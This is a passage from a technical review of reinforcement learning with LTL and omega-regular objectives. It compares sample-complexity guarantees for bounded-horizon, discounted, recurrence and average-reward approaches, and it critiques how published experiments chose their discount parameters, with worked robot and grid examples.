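A deadline also changes what the robot should do just before it. With 20 moves, the best policy tries the slow path up to 19 times. If the robot is still at start, it takes the short path on the last move, because that works with probability 0.8 and another slow try works with probability only 0.1. The robot needs this last move in 13.5% of runs, so it falls into the pit in 2.7% of runs. With 100 moves, it falls in about six runs in a million, but if the slow path succeeded only one time in a hundred,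 it would fall in 7.4%. The bound for H steps holds in every environment, but how closely the H-step objective approximates the infinite-horizon objective still depends on probabilities the engineer doesn't know.

### Discounted LTL

Discounted LTL replaces the deadline with gradual fading. Each temporal operator carries a discount factor λ below one, and a run gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict:

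- F_λ p has the value λⁿ, where n is the first position at which p holds, or 0 if p never holds.
- G_λ p has the value 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first position at which p fails, or 1 if p never fails.
- "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

For the formula F_λ G_μ safe, the best stretch of safe steps determines the value. A stretch of m steps that starts at position n is worth

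λⁿ (1 − μᵐ),

so λ rewards an early start and μ rewards a long stay. Suppose both are 0.99. A robot that reaches the dock at step 30 and stays forever scores 0.74. A robot that arrives at step 10, stays for 300 steps and then leaves for good scores 0.86, although it violates F G safe.

Under the full specification with 0.99 on every operator, the optimal policy starts with the slow path, as under ordinary LTL. If the robot is still at start after 54 failed tries, which happens in about one run in 300, the policy switches to the short path and risks the pit. By then, reaching the dock on the next move is worth only 0.58, and a first visit to the pit on that move still allows a value of 0.42.

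In return, Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every formula of this kind. If λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula, two runs that agree up to step T differ in value by at most ε, provided that

T ≥ log ε / log λ_max.

For ε = 0.05 and λ_max = 0.99, T is 299. The algorithm unrolls the environment for T steps, stores the whole history of labels in the state, and gives a single reward at the end, so an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards can then do the learning. But two labels allow four combinations per step, so over 299 steps the robot's unrolled environment would have more than 10¹⁸⁰ states. The proof shows that the problem is learnable but gives little information about the resources learning would require.

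The problem is much easier if every operator has the same discount factor. In that case, Alur and colleagues translate the formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value. For "φ or ψ", the machine tracks both parts and stores how far one is ahead, relative to what later rewards can still add. Once the lead is at least as large as what later rewards can add, the other part can't catch up, so the machine stops tracking it. This keeps the memory finite, so the sample bounds for ordinary discounted rewards apply.

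When a formula uses different discount factors, an optimal policy can need unlimited memory. In one example, an agent waits at the start for a random time k, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. The formula rewards both an early, long stay and an early departure. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 69 steps if k = 0, 127 if k = 10 and 475 if k = 50, so the agent must remember k, however large it is. In 2023, Alur and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether optimal policies for such formulas can be computed when the transition probabilities are known.

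### Why "eventually" fails and its discounted version passes

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* gives a general test that covers all of these objectives. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other.

"Eventually reach the goal" fails this test. For any H, there are two runs that both miss the goal for the first H steps, after which one reaches it at the next step and the other never does. Their values are 1 and 0. Under F_λ, the values of the same two runs differ by at most λᴴ, which approaches 0 as H grows.

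Rare events then have little effect, as with a fixed horizon. In the earlier two-room example, where the accident probability is one in a million per step, choosing the wrong room lowers the value under G_λ by only about 0.0001 when λ = 0.99.

Uniform continuity guarantees that H exists, and computability lets the user find it. An objective is computable if a program can read a run letter by letter and output its value to any requested accuracy. Such a program stops after finitely many letters on every run, and because there are only finitely many possible letters at each step, one H is enough for all runs. The user can find it without any data from the environment by trying H = 1, 2, 3, ... and running the program on every word of length H, until the program finishes on all of them without trying to read another letter.

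The two-discount scheme passes the test when γ_B and γ are fixed below one. If γ is the larger of the two, everything after step H adds at most γᴴ to the return, because the remaining return never exceeds 1. At γ = 0.99999 and an error of 0.05, H is about 300,000. (The published formula for H rounds log₂ γ up to a whole number. For any γ above one half that gives zero, and the formula then divides by it. The proof works without the rounding.)

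Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. One objective in the same paper gives the value 1 to every run except abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep growing. The objective fails the test because it isn't continuous at that run. But no positional policy in a finite MDP produces that run with positive probability, so any positional policy a learner returns is optimal. The paper reports no objective of this sort in earlier work, so in practice an objective that fails the test is suspect.

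### Making the surrogate the real goal

The same paper calls the discounted rewards proxies for LTL that become exact only in an "unreachable limit". An engineer can also drop the LTL formula and use the discounted reward, with its parameters fixed, as the objective. The finite-sample bound then applies directly to the objective, with no threshold to exceed and no conversion error. But this is suitable only if the engineer wants the behavior that maximizes the discounted reward.

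This can be reasonable for a single operator. Suppose a machine breaks down for good with probability 1 − λ after each step. It survives n steps with probability λⁿ, so the expected value of F_λ p is the probability that p happens before the breakdown, and the expected value of G_λ p is the probability that the breakdown comes before p fails. An engineer who expects a robot to last 1,000 steps can therefore set λ to 0.999. The discount factor is then a property of the robot, which the engineer can estimate from maintenance records.

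Littman and colleagues built a logic on this idea in 2017. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, and the value of a run is the probability that it satisfies the formula with these expiries. The logic is PAC-learnable, but the horizon in the proof grows quickly with the number of operators, because the proof uses the time until all of them expire in the same step. With an expiry probability of 0.01 and an error of 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps for one operator and about 30,000 for two. Alur and colleagues also criticise the logic's semantics as unclear when operators are nested.

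The two-discount reward is harder to endorse. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in the earlier distant-charger example, it ranks a policy that often gets stuck above one that is slow but certain to succeed. Few engineers would agree with that ranking, and nobody chose those values to express a preference between slowness and failure. A user who wants a discounted goal is better off starting from discounted LTL or a service life, because the user can say in advance what each parameter means.

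### Bounds for recurrence with a simulator

Another approach is to keep the original satisfaction probability and assume more about the setting. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, do this for recurrence objectives, which require the agent to visit a set of states infinitely often. A Büchi objective on a product MDP has this form. They also allow a constraint. For example, an agent may have to maximize the probability of servicing a site infinitely often while returning to a charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.9. Extending the constrained problem to omega-regular objectives is still future work.

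Their learner has a generative model and works in four steps:

1. It draws N samples from every state-action pair and records which transitions occur.
2. From this graph, it finds the maximal end components, those that no larger end component contains.
3. It merges each component into one state with an extra action, "stay", which means remaining there forever. Staying succeeds if the component contains a target state.
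4. It solves the smaller problem, which is now about reaching the right component, with an existing average-reward algorithm.

There is no discount factor and no ζ. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair. B is an upper bound on the expected time that any deterministic positional policy takes to settle in a recurrent class. The number p is a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities of transitions inside the maximal end components. The user has to know both.

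The first term is the number of samples needed to find the components. After N samples of each state-action pair, the learner has missed an internal transition with probability at most |S|²|A| · e^(−Np), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 80 states, four actions and p = 0.001, about 13,100 samples per pair bring this below 5%. If B is 100 and ε is 0.05, the second term is 40,000, ignoring constants. A simulator can generate this many samples, and the guarantee bounds the error in the satisfaction probability itself.

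Wagner and colleagues also show that knowing B isn't enough. In their example, action a succeeds with probability 1/2, while action b lets the agent try repeatedly to reach a target state, with probability β of success on each try. If β is positive, however small, the agent visits the target infinitely often with probability 1, so b is the right choice. If β = 0, b never succeeds. Every policy settles within two steps in both cases, so knowing B doesn't help distinguish them. Any learner with a generative model needs on the order of 1/p samples per pair to do so. The B/ε² term is also unavoidable, so the bound is nearly optimal.

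Constraints also change the form of the best policy. Suppose leaving the start leads to the goal or to a forbidden state with equal probability, and the user tolerates the forbidden state in at most 10% of runs. The agent should then leave in 20% of runs. Even a randomized positional policy can't do this, because if it has any chance of leaving at each step, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1. The agent has to decide at random once, before the run, whether to leave, and keep to that decision.

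A learner that isn't given values for p and B can guess them and loosen its guesses as the data grow, but it then converges only in the limit, without a finite-sample bound.

### Average reward without restarts

Some systems have no simulator and cannot be reset. Kazemi and colleagues learn from one uninterrupted run by assuming that the environment is communicating, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Since the agent can always recover, it can satisfy an absolute liveness specification either with probability 1 or not at all. Giving one point per accepting transition is therefore less dangerous here than in the second Rabin counterexample, where the strategy that earned more reward could fail permanently. The restriction to absolute liveness excludes "never touch the hazard", which a single step can violate permanently. The robot could learn F G safe this way,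 but not its full specification.

A communicating environment doesn't guarantee a communicating product. For "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", the automaton must choose one of the two and can't switch afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state and gives a negative reward c. Resetting finitely often does no harm, because if the rest of a run satisfies an absolute liveness specification, so does the whole run.

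The learner then uses Differential Q-learning, which has no discount factor and instead subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. But the penalty c has its own threshold. Suppose a specification accepts either staying in region A forever or visiting B infinitely often. The agent can visit B every ten steps, for an average reward of 0.1. It can also stay in A, but only for 99 steps at a time. If it repeatedly collects 99 points there, leaves, resets and returns, it never satisfies the specification, yet at c = −1 its average reward is about 0.97. The correct policy has the higher average reward only if c is below about −89.

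Kazemi and colleagues prove that a sufficient penalty c exists. Their proof sets c to −1/f, where f is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets under policies that keep resetting. That frequency depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the theorem guarantees convergence "for a suitable value of c" and gives no number of samples. This approach suits a system that can't restart, but an engineer can't use it to set a sample budget.

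### Supplying a fact about the environment

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* gives an algorithm that needs no simulator and covers all omega-regular objectives, but the user must supply the ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps within which a run under any positional policy visits every state of some recurrent class twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. The sample bound is then about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's grid world, which has 12 product states, T is 19 at ε = 0.05. The guarantee of a policy within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best then requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. A user who knows only the smallest transition probability can use it to bound T, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For this grid world, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 20 billion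 steps, compared with the true value of 19.

If the supplied value is too cautious, the learner takes more samples than it needs. If it is too optimistic, the guarantee is void, and the user may not be able to tell from the output. Suppose the recurrence example's choice between a and b occurs in an 80-state product, and the engineer states that p is at least 0.001 when β is actually one in a million. With 13,100 samples per pair, the learner has a 1.3% chance of seeing the decisive transition. Otherwise it treats β as zero and returns a, which succeeds half the time, although b would always succeed. Data can sometimes refute the engineer's value, for instance if a transition occurs once in 100,000 samples, but they can't confirm it.

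| Option | Objective | Assumption | Guarantee | Missing number and who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded horizon | Satisfaction within H steps | None about probabilities | Finite-sample | H, from the user, as part of the task |
| Discounted LTL | Value that fades with time | Every discount factor below one | Finite-sample | Each λ, from the user, as a preference or a service life |
| Surrogate as the goal | Discounted reward at fixed γ_B and γ | The user accepts its ranking of policies | Finite-sample | γ_B and γ, from the user |
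| Constrained recurrence | Probability of visiting a set infinitely often | Generative model | Finite-sample | p and B, from someone who knows the system |
| Average reward | Absolute liveness specifications only | Communicating environment | Convergence in the limit | Penalty c, from the user, without a formula that data can fill in |
| Known recurrence time | Any omega-regular specification | Restarts from the initial state | Finite-sample | T or the smallest transition probability, from someone who knows the system |

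## Checking how published results chose their parameters

An engineer who can't supply any of these numbers will probably copy ζ or γ from a published experiment. Whether that is sensible depends on how the researchers chose the value. They may have fixed it before training, tried a range of values and reported all the results, or kept the value whose policy matched an answer they already knew.

The table covers experiments with tabular learners. The model checkers in its last column use the true transition probabilities.

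| Experiment | Discount-like parameters | Training | Runs | Selection | Check of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues, 2018, 21 models | not given | not given | not given | not given | model checker |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2018, "deferred" | ζ up to 0.9999 | 20,000 episodes of 80 steps | 5 per value | sweep | model checker |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, 2019 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 100,000 episodes of 100 or 1,000 steps | 1 for the policies, 100 for the error curve | not given | error of the values, first task only |
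| Shao, 2025 | U = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | 1.2 to 6 million steps | 100 | calculation for one environment, with a small sweep there | model checker every 10,000 steps |
| Kazemi and colleagues, without resets | ζ and γ_B from 0.5 to 0.995, γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 | 10 million steps | 200 combinations per method and model | random draws from a range that contains working values | satisfaction probability |
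| Kazemi and colleagues, with resets | listed only for their own method | up to 12 million steps | 5 | tuning by hand | model checker |

### Tasks that forgive a bad parameter

Bozkurt and colleagues don't explain how they chose their settings, which are natural ones to copy because their paper introduced the two-discount scheme. In the first task, a robot on a small grid must reach a safe cell that it can never leave, without touching an unsafe one. The policy and the map of values come from a single run. They repeated the training 100 times to plot the error in the values, which requires knowing the true values. For the second task, in which a robot looks after a nursery, they show the learned actions in the four most visited of the 47 automaton states and describe the routes, but report no measured satisfaction probability.

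The first task would have worked with much lower settings. A robot that commits in the wrong place visits one accepting state and then fails, so at γ_B = 0.99 it gets at most 0.01 of undeserved credit. The shortcut touches an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. At γ = 0.99999, the safe detour would have to be about 22,000 steps longer before the shortcut scored higher, and the grid has only 20 cells. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works on this task, but it tells us almost nothing about whether 0.99 and 0.99999 are high enough for a task with leaks or long cycles.

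The 2018 preprint by Hahn and colleagues appears to offer a broader test, with 21 models that have between 3 and 122 states and automata that have up to 25. For each model, it lists the maximum satisfaction probability that the learner computed and the model checker confirmed, but not the ζ used to compute it.

For most of these models, though, ζ hardly matters in theory. In 19 of the 21, the best satisfaction probability is 1, so every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimum. The exceptions are frozenSmall, at 0.823, and dpenny, at 0.5. The objective of frozenSmall is to reach a goal. A run takes no accepting transition before it reaches the goal and can't fail afterward, so there is no undeserved credit and every ζ works there too. Only in dpenny could a ζ below the threshold have changed the exact optimum. Results on the other 20 can still reveal that a learner's estimates are too rough,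 as those on "deferred" do at low ζ, but they can't show that anyone chose ζ above a threshold, because those models have no threshold.

### A calculated value that fails on its own example

Shao comes closest to choosing the parameters by calculation. The experiments, which first appeared in a 2023 paper by Shao and Kwiatkowska, use U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 on all three tasks. Shao describes these as loose settings that ensure optimality, and supports this with a calculation for the first environment, a grid with two routes.

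- Going up takes the robot along nine accepting cells to a dead end, so this route never satisfies the specification.
- Going down takes it to a gate, which lets it through with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops it on a forbidden cell. Behind the gate, a row of ordinary cells leads to an accepting cell where it can stay forever.

Shao concludes that U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 are sufficient here, based on estimates of how many accepting and non-accepting states a run passes through and an assumed gap of about 0.5 between the best policy and the next best.

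They aren't. The theorem is meant to cover every reward scheme with rewards up to U, including the one that always pays U. Under that scheme the upper route has value

γ · (1 − 0.9⁹),

because the robot takes one ordinary step and then collects nine rewards. The lower route takes ten ordinary steps and has value

0.8 · γ¹⁰.

At γ = 0.95, the upper route has a value of 0.58 and the lower one 0.48, so the optimal policy is the one that never succeeds. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.61 and 0.72, so the lower route correctly ranks higher. These values leave out the step on which the robot commits, which both routes share.

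The experiments used γ = 0.99, and in most of them the reward also starts near zero and grows with the number of accepting visits, which makes the dead end even less attractive. When Shao tested sensitivity to γ and U in this environment, the learner failed to find the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 or U = 0.5, and did well at γ = 0.995 or U = 0.01. Shao did not test γ = 0.95, the recommended value based on the calculation. Testing it with constant rewards would have exposed the error.

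The settings for the competing methods also need checking. For the two-discount scheme, Shao used γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 instead of the original 0.99 and 0.99999. For the sink construction, ζ was 0.995 in the gate environment and 0.99 in the other two. The experimental appendix gives no reason for any of these values.

The choice of ζ affects the comparison. An episode in the gate environment has 100 steps, and the robot needs at least ten to reach the final cell. That leaves at most 90 accepting transitions, so at ζ = 0.995 even a successful episode reaches the sink at most about 36% of the time. At ζ = 0.9, the counterpart of U = 0.1, nearly every successful episode would bring a reward, and the sink construction would still rank the routes correctly, by 0.8 to 0.61. Some of the slow learning in Shao's plots is therefore probably due to setting ζ to 0.995.

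### Sweeping and tuning by hand

Kazemi and colleagues ran two experiments comparing their average-reward learner with the sink construction and the two-discount scheme on ten models. They handled parameters very differently in the two experiments.

The first allows no resets, and the older methods may have no working setting without them, so the researchers didn't tune anything. They drew 200 random combinations of parameters for each method and model, trained each for 10 million steps, and plotted the mean, minimum and maximum satisfaction probability. On many models, every combination for the older methods ended at 0, while the average-reward learner reached 1 on every model with at least some of its combinations. This is the fairest design in the table because the plot shows failures as well as successes. It still uses prior knowledge, since the endpoints of the parameter ranges come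 from settings that had already converged in experiments with resets.

The sampling distribution matters too. The researchers sampled γ log-uniformly between 0.99 and 0.99999, but log γ is almost linear over such a narrow range, so the draws are nearly uniform in γ itself. Only about 20 of 200 draws have an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), above 1,000 steps, and about two have one above 10,000. For ζ, between one and two draws in 200 are above 0.99. If the researchers had sampled 1/(1 − γ) log-uniformly instead, about 67 draws would have fallen in each of the three factors of ten between 100 and 100,000. The choice of distribution probably didn't decide the result, since without resets the older methods can get stuck in automaton states from which no later step recovers. But on a task that is hard because of the threshold, the sweep would barely test the relevant settings.

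In the second experiment, which allows the older methods to reset, Kazemi and colleagues tuned all parameters by hand to minimise training time, "while verifying with a model checker that the produced strategies are optimal". The average-reward learner was fastest on three of the ten models, tied on one and slower on six. On frozenSmall it took 0.99 seconds, against 20.23 for the sink construction and 9.88 for the two-discount scheme, but on the largest grid it took 16.43 seconds, against 3.45 and 3.09 respectively.

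These learning times are for the final settings and don't include the search for them. Eight models worked with the default reset penalty of −1, one needed −2 and one used −150. Someone with a new model would have to find out which penalty it needs, and the researchers had a model checker to help them do this.

### Why a known answer makes selection easier

Suppose a researcher trains at ζ = 0.9, uses a model checker to test whether the policy is optimal, and raises ζ to 0.99 and then 0.999 until it is. The learner itself is still model-free, but the procedure as a whole is not, because the rule for when to stop raising ζ depends on the transition probabilities. If those probabilities were different, the same training data could lead the researcher to stop at a different ζ. Chang and Bansal's stopping rule for their undiscounted learner used the model in the same way, since it compared the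 learner's table with the true values.

Trying many settings also makes a match more likely by chance. Suppose a learner picks between two actions at random, whatever ζ is. A researcher who tries ten settings and keeps one that matches the known answer will report success with probability 1,023/1,024.

Once the parameters are fixed, a model checker is the best test available for grading a policy, since it covers infinite runs and has no sampling error. Shao runs PRISM, a widely used model checker, every 10,000 training steps to plot a learning curve for the real objective. The same thesis also recommends using these evaluations to "tune key hyperparameters", which doesn't work in an unknown environment. Readers can't easily tell afterwards whether a checker was used only for grading or also for tuning. Mungojerrie, for example, contains both the learner and the checker and reads the environment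 from one model file, so checking a result and adjusting ζ take a minute each.

A benchmark result tuned this way shows that some setting lets the method find the optimal policy on this model in a reasonable number of steps. This is useful because the theorems don't bound the number of steps. But like the theorems, the result only establishes that a suitable ζ exists, and the user still has to find it. Yang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in their experiments by stating that they had tuned the learners to converge within a given budget.

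### When there is no known answer

Recent deep-learning systems work in environments too large for a model checker, so their designers can't choose parameters by comparing results with an exact answer. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) trains a single neural network, StructLTL, to follow LTL formulas it has never seen. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) extends it to formulas with numerical parameters, such as the position a robot arm must carry a cube to.

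Neither system learns from a ζ-type reward. During training, Jackermeier and colleagues give the network a short sequence of subgoals, with a reward of +1 for completing it and −1 for a violation. They describe this as an approximation of the satisfaction probability. No theorem sets a threshold to exceed, but discounting can still favour speed over safety. When a formula allows several routes through its automaton, StructLTL follows the one with the highest learned discounted value. For example, at γ = 0.99 and ignoring penalties, a route that succeeds half the time after 50 steps would be worth 0.30, while a route that always succeeds after 200 steps would be worth only 0.13.

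The evaluation uses fresh runs. Both groups trained with ten random seeds, tested on 512 episodes, and reported 95% confidence intervals. For tasks that end, they measured the success rate. In the hardest environment of Cloete and colleagues, it rose from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1% when they added a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal. They designed this extra reward to leave the optimal policy for the original reward unchanged, but it can't correct an original reward that ranks policies wrongly.

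Tasks that never end are harder to score. StructLTL counts visits to accepting states over 1,000 steps, and PlatoLTL counts them over 2,000. On one such task, StructLTL averaged 646 visits, compared with 563 for an earlier system. That average could come from a policy that stays in the target forever in about 65% of episodes, or from one that stays for 646 steps in every episode, then leaves for good and so never satisfies the formula.

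The count also applies the one-point rule, this time as a test score. In the second Rabin counterexample with p = 0.9, anyone who used this score to choose a discount factor would pick one that produces the risky strategy. A reviewer should also ask for the share of runs that violate the formula, which Jackermeier and colleagues plot during training for tasks that a run can violate.

### Five checks for a new result

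For a new result in an environment whose probabilities nobody knows, the following checks are possible.

1. **Report a sweep.** Space the values evenly in the logarithm of 1/(1 − ζ), for example 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and fix the range before training. Show every value and every seed, including those that failed.

2. **Double the horizon.** Retrain with 1/(1 − ζ) twice as large and see whether the policy changes. Allow at least twice as many updates, because values rise half as fast, and compare only states that the policy can reach.

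3. **Vary the rarest transition.** In a simulator, change the smallest probability that might affect the outcome by factors of ten, in both directions, and retrain at the same ζ. A model checker is welcome here, since the parameters are already fixed.

4. **Test the final policy on fresh runs.** Use none of the runs that served for training or for choosing ζ, and give the number and length of the runs. With no violation in 512 runs, the chance of a violation within that length is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

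5. **State the claim that remains.** It should name the range of horizons, the range of probabilities and the length of the test runs.

In the two-discount scheme, the second check can miss an error if it lengthens both horizons by the same factor. At γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the earlier policy with one accepting state per 1,000 steps has value 0.50 and wrongly ranks below a policy with value 0.60. Doubling both horizons leaves the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) unchanged, so the value stays at 0.50 and the check doesn't reveal the error. Doubling 1/(1 − γ_B) and quadrupling 1/(1 − γ) halves the ratio and raises the value to 0.67. The learner then switches to the earlier policy, which always succeeds, and this change reveals the error.

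### A wrong policy that passes

Doubling can also miss an error in the plain sink construction. In the leaky example, a succeeds with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.9. Suppose p, the chance per step of leaving the leaky state, is one in 10,000.

| 1/(1 − ζ) | Score of a | Score of b | Learned action with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 | a |
| 200 | 0.996 | 0.9 | a |
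| 400 | 0.992 | 0.9 | a |
| 800 | 0.985 | 0.9 | a |
| 1,600 | 0.972 | 0.9 | a |
| 3,200 | 0.952 | 0.9 | a |
| 6,400 | 0.922 | 0.9 | a |
| 12,800 | 0.888 | 0.9 | b |

A reviewer who starts at ζ = 0.99 and repeatedly doubles the horizon will get the same wrong action for the first six doublings, and the action will change only at the seventh. If p were one in a million, the wrong action would persist through 13 doublings.

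The scores are a better warning sign than the policy. The score of a falls each time the horizon doubles, and at first its gap from 1 roughly doubles too (0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.015). A value that keeps falling as the horizon grows suggests that it includes credit for transient accepting transitions. But the first change is only 0.002, which is easily lost in the noise of a learned table. And if the training data include no exit from the leaky state, the learned value will be 1 at every horizon. The chance of no exit in 10,000 steps in that state is 37%.

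Testing on fresh runs can make matters worse. In a test of 1,000 steps, about 9.5% of runs under action a leave the leaky state, and a fifth of those end in the dead end. So a fails in about 1.9% of the test runs and b in 10%. The test favours a, the wrong action, even though it includes the failures that make a worse. Action a fails more often than b only when the runs are longer than about 6,900 steps.

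Varying the probability of the rarest transition does find the error. At ζ = 0.99, the learner with exact values chooses b if p is 0.1 and a if p is 0.01 or less. Since b is right in all these cases, the switch shows that ζ is too low for small p. But the reviewer can only run this check if they know that the leaky state has an exit and can change its probability in a simulator, and an exit that nobody has seen won't be in the simulator.

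Suppose the reviewer has done all the other checks, with p at one in 10,000, and has stopped at a horizon of 6,400. The remaining claim is roughly that the learner chose a for horizons from 100 to 6,400, and that about 2% of fresh runs of 1,000 steps ended in the dead end. Both statements are true and useful to someone whose machine runs for 1,000 steps at a time. They don't support the false claim that a maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.
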